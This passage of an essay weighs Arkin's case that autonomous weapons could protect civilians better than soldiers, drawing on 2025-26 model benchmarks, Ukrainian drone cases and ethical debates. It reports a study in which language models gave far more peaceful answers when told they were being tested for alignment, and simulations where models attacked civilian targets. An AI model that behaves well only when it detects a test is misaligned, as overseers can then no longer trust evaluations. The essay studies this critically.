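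A harder problem is that the government that owns the robots could control what they refuse to do. It could change the prohibitions, label a whole village as combatants or remove the governor. It would need only a few engineers to cooperate, where it once needed thousands of soldiers. Armies also have legitimate reasons to want an override, because a robot that wrongly refuses to fire could get their own troops killed. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military questions, already counts refusal as a type of failure, although the models rarely refused. An international inspector might protect the governor from tampering, but armies would have to give outsiders access to their weapons' software. Without such a check, the robots' refusals would protect civilians only from officers who can't change the software.

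### Tests of machines in 2025 and 2026

The best test of Arkin's claim would put machines and soldiers in the same situations and score both against the laws of war. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Recent studies test language models without comparing them to soldiers, and they describe the situations in words, so they don't test whether a machine can recognise who is a combatant and who is a civilian.

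*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, including dilemmas such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied. The worst, Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B, complied in 31%, and in 7.5% after the researchers compressed it to run on limited hardware. Small models matter because a drone that loses its radio link has to rely on the computer it carries.

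Li and colleagues attribute most violations to the models' failure to notice that a rule applied. Refusal rates did not reliably predict compliance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less often when it did answer. Military lawyers wrote the scoring rules, but three of the tested models applied them and so helped to grade their own answers. Companies have since released stronger models.

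The 92% is not comparable with the soldiers' answers in the 2006 survey, because the survey counted soldiers over months of deployment, while *WARBENCH* counts decisions in cases that its designers chose for their legal difficulty.

An earlier study suggests that lacking emotions may not be enough to keep machines restrained. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, all of which attacked civilian targets. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

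Good test results may not carry over to battle either. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 language models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he told them they were being tested for alignment with human values. Starting a war differs from fighting one lawfully, but a weapon that follows the rules only when it detects a test would make any trial of Arkin's claim unreliable. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a method for assessing the legal and ethical readiness of such weapons, which would have to deal with this problem.

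### Zaporizhzhia and the surrenders in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drones were fully autonomous. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but they had no antennas for contact with an operator and sent no radio signals. The experts believe that an operator programmed the drones to fly to the station, where they used their training to pick out a final target such as a propane tank.

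Sparrow doubts that this made the drone fully autonomous. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people chose the station, decided that the drone should attack gas cylinders, and launched it. He compares it to older weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for enemy radars and crashes into them. The drone probably counts as autonomous under Arkin's broader definition, since it reportedly picked out the tank by itself.

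The drone was not the kind of system Arkin proposed, as nothing in the reported findings suggests that it checked for civilians or could decide to hold its fire. It may have recognised its target correctly, in which case the people who chose a petrol station were at fault. The deaths show that an army can build autonomy cheaply and leave out the restraint, but not that a robot with a working governor would fail. Arkin warned that robots without suitable precautions could make existing violations worse.

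Ukraine's ground robots offer Arkin's claim less support than they first seem to. The World's *Russian soldiers surrender to unmanned robots on Ukraine's front line* reports that in April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described how his forces had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. In the autumn Ukraine announced that an operation involving armed ground robots had led more than 250 Russians to surrender. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify the number. Some of the prisoners said they had run out of food and had been eating bark and grass, so the robots were not the only reason they surrendered.

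People in distant command centres controlled the robots in the autumn operation, and Ukrainian soldiers guarded the prisoners. The World doesn't say how Ukraine controlled the robots in April, but Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*, reports that the vast majority of robots on both sides are remote-controlled. These cases suggest that soldiers will surrender to a force that fights through machines, and that operators who are out of danger can accept the surrender. They don't show whether software can recognise a surrender, which Arkin's robot would have to do by itself, or how many Russians tried to surrender to a machine and died.

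## If robots broke the laws of war less often, would that justify using them?

In his 2013 essay, Arkin argues that if engineers eventually build robots that break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, fewer noncombatants will die, and there may therefore be a moral imperative to use the robots. He concludes that a ban is premature because it would come before anyone knew whether robots could protect civilians better.

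Arkin is careful about the third step, writing only that a moral imperative "may even exist" and adding that peace is always preferable to war. He is less careful about the second, where he writes that better compliance with the law "equates to a saving of noncombatant lives". That is true only if the rest of the war stays the same, including the number of attacks that commanders order.

### The precision-weapons analogy

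Arkin supports the moral imperative by comparing autonomous weapons to precision-guided munitions. He writes that Human Rights Watch had stated a similar imperative to use those munitions in cities, so its call to ban autonomous weapons "seems contradictory". In 2015 he went further and described autonomous weapons as, in effect, "mobile precision-guided munitions".

His source is Human Rights Watch's *International Humanitarian Law Issues In A Potential War In Iraq* (2003), a briefing paper published a month before the invasion. It recommends that armies use only precision-guided munitions in populated areas. The phrase "moral imperative" is Arkin's; Human Rights Watch appealed instead to the legal duty to take all feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians. But his paraphrase is fair in spirit. An army that is going to attack a target among civilians should use an accurate bomb if it has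 one.

However, Human Rights Watch said that such bombs protect civilians only "with the proper intelligence, and assuming no technical failure or human error". It found that five of the ten worst incidents of civilian deaths in the 1999 air war in Yugoslavia were attacks on supposed military convoys or transport routes where many civilians turned out to be present. In one, NATO aircraft mistook refugees on a road for a military target and killed 73 people. These attacks went wrong in identifying the target, a task that guided bombs leave to people but autonomous weapons take over. Human Rights Watch could therefore favour guided bombs and oppose autonomous weapons without contradicting itself. But if robots proved better than aircrews at identifying targets, its own reasoning about feasible precautions would support using them.

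The invasion then showed how precision can backfire. Human Rights Watch (2003) reported that 50 American strikes on Iraqi leaders had killed dozens of civilians but none of the leaders. American forces had located their targets mainly from intercepted satellite phone calls, which gave a position only to within 100 metres. According to Slate, the accuracy of the bombs gave the planners false confidence. No American commander would have bombed a residential area with a weapon that usually missed by 100 metres, but a precise bomb aimed using such poor information had the same effect.

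One of Arkin's examples avoids much of this problem. In 2015 he suggested a cruise missile that could decide when not to fire. If a person chooses the target and the missile can only call off the attack, its software can't select a new target by mistake.

### From a lower error rate to fewer deaths

Robots could have the same effect as the bombs in Iraq. In a hypothetical example, soldiers carry out 1,000 engagements and wrongfully harm civilians in 5% of them, or 50. Robots do so in only 3% of engagements, but commanders send them out twice as often because no soldiers are at risk. The robots therefore wrongfully harm civilians in 60 engagements.

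| Invented example | Engagements | Rate of wrongful harm | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Robots | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |

Each engagement is safer for civilians, but more civilians come to harm. Robots reduce the number of cases only if

N<sub>r</sub> / N<sub>s</sub> < p<sub>s</sub> / p<sub>r</sub>

where N is the number of engagements, p is the rate of wrongful harm, and r and s stand for robots and soldiers. Here the limit is 5/3, so the robots could carry out 1,666 engagements before they did worse than the soldiers.

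The limit falls once lawful harm counts too. Suppose soldiers and robots each harm civilians in another 4% of engagements, in ways the rule of proportionality permits. The totals become 90 cases for the soldiers and 140 for the robots, and the robots would have to fight in fewer than 1,286 engagements to stay below the soldiers' total.

These sums assume that the extra 1,000 engagements would not replace other military action. If the robots replaced 1,000 artillery attacks that wrongfully harmed civilians 10% of the time, they would prevent 100 cases of wrongful harm and cause 30. So Arkin's second step could still be right, depending on what commanders would otherwise have done.

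The number of wars could also rise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes soldiers' deaths as a political barrier to war and reports that studies suggest countries start conflicts more readily when they can rely on autonomous systems. Armies have not yet deployed such weapons widely, so nobody has observed this effect directly. But according to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states supported a 2025 UN resolution that listed a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns.

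The break-even condition applies to wars as well. If robots cut wrongful harm by 40% in each war, as in the per-engagement example, the benefit disappears once wars of the same size become two-thirds more common. Wallach, one of the two ethicists from whom Arkin took the idea of bounded morality, argued in 2015 that a single accidental war would wipe out any benefit. That must depend on the war, since a border clash wouldn't cancel out decades of safer fighting but a war between major powers could.

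Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the objection would also apply to earlier military technology. The philosopher Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, points out that any weapon that works at a distance makes war safer for whoever has it first, and he expects the risk of war to fall again once the other side has it too. He thinks autonomy adds little to what remote control has already done. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Erich Riesen similarly asks for evidence that autonomous weapons differ from earlier technology that made war safer for soldiers.

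They are right that a drone pilot in Nevada is already out of danger. But a remotely piloted drone needs trained operators and a working radio or satellite link, which limits how many an army can use at once. Autonomy removes much of that limit, so it could increase the number of attacks even if it made soldiers no safer. Müller accepts that the overall result depends on how much less bad wars become and how much more likely they become.

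The philosopher Ryan Tonkens made a broader version of this point in a response to Arkin, arguing that even if machines behaved better than people in some situations, a war that included them might not be more ethical overall. The remaining human soldiers would still commit crimes, and they would face complicated new ethical problems created by automated warfare. Tonkens sympathised with Arkin's motives and agreed that if armies build such machines, they should program them to behave ethically. But he asked whether lethal robots are the best protection against human misconduct.

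### Soldiers with better tools

Armies have simpler ways to protect civilians than using robots. Human Rights Watch found that the use of cluster munitions in populated places was the largest single cause of civilian casualties in the coalition's operations during the invasion of Iraq. These weapons, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians. Commanders could have prevented many of those casualties by ordering troops not to fire such weapons into towns.

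Another option is to give soldiers machines that advise them. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet.

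Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. A figure in a second-floor window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and he believes software can calculate probabilities but can't judge which it is. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

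His story is good evidence that soldiers need help, but weaker evidence that a person should still make the decision, because a person's judgment failed. A machine with the same reports might have failed too, since the reports all agreed. The victims were also fellow soldiers rather than civilians.

Like better training, advisory machines would raise the standard robots have to beat. Suppose a warning system in the invented example halved the soldiers' rate of wrongful harm to 2.5%. They would then harm civilians in 25 of their 1,000 engagements, and robots at 3% would do worse even if commanders ordered no extra attacks. A remote operator with the same warnings could also wait before firing without risking their own life.

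In 2015 Arkin welcomed "ethical advisory systems" for soldiers, but he didn't explain why autonomous robots would be better. He could reply that a frightened or angry soldier may ignore the advice. He could also argue that some fights are too fast for a person, or take place where no radio signal gets through. A slower weapon with a human operator may be useless to a ship under missile attack. The moral imperative is more plausible in such cases than in room clearing, where an assisted soldier or a remotely controlled robot could do the job.

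### Dignity and respect

Opponents of autonomous weapons have often warned that robots would kill civilians by mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he had come to see this focus as "a strategic mistake". An objection based on errors weakens as machines improve, but others would remain even if robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

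The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that only a human being can legitimately decide to take a life, so armies must not delegate the decision to a machine, however accurate it is. Christof Heyns described the same view in his 2013 UN report, which Müller quotes, writing that some critics think robots should not have the power to decide who lives and dies even if they could obey the law. He also conceded that robots might comply with the law in some circumstances, "especially if used alongside human soldiers", which is how Arkin wants to use them.

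Sparrow tries to explain why using such robots would still be wrong. He follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in arguing that an attacker must treat even an enemy as a person, which includes recognising that he might have a right not to be attacked. If a robot picks the target, nobody does this. Sparrow sees a difficulty with this argument, because the robot may be just a tool of the officer who launches it, and officers already fire cruise missiles at people whose names they don't know.

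Sparrow therefore relies partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse doesn't make the dead soldier suffer, but it is a war crime because people widely see it as contempt for his humanity. He argues that most people feel the same way about sending a robot to kill someone.

Jenkins and Purves (2016) reply, in an article also called *Robots and Respect*, that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Their argument is persuasive about anonymity, since mines and cruise missiles also kill strangers. It is less persuasive about convention, because people can treat one weapon as more degrading than another even if the two are otherwise alike. But good evidence that robots spared civilians might change that convention.

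Acting on the dignity objection can also lead to more deaths. In the invented example, using soldiers instead of robots for 1,000 engagements would mean 20 more cases of wrongful harm. A civilian shot by an enraged soldier isn't treated with respect either. Some writers have argued that civilians would choose the safer weapon, but Sparrow answers that people whom an army threatens either way can't give meaningful consent. He is right that their preference wouldn't excuse the attack, but if the attack is going ahead anyway, their preference still seems a good reason to use the weapon that endangers them less.

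Sparrow also questions whether soldiers' actual conduct is the right standard. A force that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse itself by saying that others kill three. Soldiers can choose to obey the law, so he thinks it is reasonable to demand that they always do. On this view, it is wrong to send a robot that will predictably break the law, even if only rarely. But a commander who sends a thousand soldiers into a city can also predict that some of them will break the law, and few people think this always makes it wrong to send them.

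### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could create a "responsibility gap". If a robot kills a surrendering soldier, its commander may have used it as instructed, and its designers may have built what the army ordered. Nobody can meaningfully punish the robot. If a just war requires that someone answer for such a death, armies must not use weapons that leave nobody to blame.

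Arkin argues that a human must always bear responsibility, because robots are not moral agents. He would hold scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders or soldiers to account for violations, as with any other weapon. But this doesn't settle who is to blame if they all took reasonable care.

Müller accepts that sometimes nobody would be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. If an exceptional flood destroys a properly built bridge, people call the deaths accidental and go on building bridges. He would set technical standards for autonomous weapons, hold makers and users responsible for breaching them, and treat the remaining deaths as accidents. This is a reasonable way to deal with rare failures, but the people who risk their lives on a bridge also benefit from the bridge. Civilians in an enemy town benefit from a robot only if it harms fewer of them than the alternative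 would, so Müller's reply depends on Arkin's unproven claim that robots would do less harm than human soldiers.

Müller adds that the robots' recordings could make war crimes easier to prove. However, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that fewer people would be present to report what happened, so outsiders might learn less despite the army's extra recordings.

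Riesen sees a benefit in moving responsibility from young soldiers to senior commanders, companies and governments. He argues that spreading guilt among many people is better than placing it all on one. An existing principle holds that states shouldn't expose their troops to unnecessary danger, and he extends it to psychological harm and the burden of guilt. He therefore thinks states would have strong moral reasons to use autonomous weapons even if they complied with the laws of war only as well as remotely controlled ones.

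That standard is easier to meet than Arkin's, because it counts the benefit to soldiers as well as to civilians. But guilt and the fear of blame also make people careful. Riesen answers that spreading responsibility can't change how a robot behaves. Spreading responsibility could still affect how thoroughly a company tests the robot and where a commander sends it.

### A ban or a moratorium?

Arkin's policy is more cautious than "moral imperative" suggests. He opposes a ban only for now, and he would accept one if international society chose it. In 2013 he backed a moratorium to ensure that the weapons met international standards before anyone considered deploying them. In 2015 he supported a moratorium on "development and deployment" until robots could protect noncombatants better than soldiers do. He added that he would not be averse to a ban if that goal proved unreachable, and that robots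 should have an override to keep meaningful human control.

Some of Arkin's arguments against a ban also count against a moratorium. He doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, citing Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139, but a moratorium would be just as hard to enforce. Müller also opposes a ban but doesn't think one would be futile, since states have banned antipersonnel mines and chemical weapons.

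A moratorium and a ban differ mainly in what happens if robots turn out to be better than human soldiers. Under a moratorium, armies could start using robots once the robots passed an agreed test, whereas under a ban, states would first have to change the treaty. There is no agreed test yet, though Arkin has worked on one with Wagner and colleagues. Until there is, a moratorium as broad as the one Arkin supported in 2015 would prohibit much the same things as a ban.

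This overlap helped Arkin work with his opponents. In October 2019 he, Russell and several other researchers published *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. They recommended a time-limited moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions. They also wrote that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to noncombatants. Supporters of a ban could agree with that statement because it covers machines that advise soldiers as well as machines that choose targets.

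Governments have adopted neither a ban nor a moratorium. A week-long UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Armies can therefore still deploy autonomous weapons without first showing that the weapons obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, the condition Arkin wanted a moratorium to impose.
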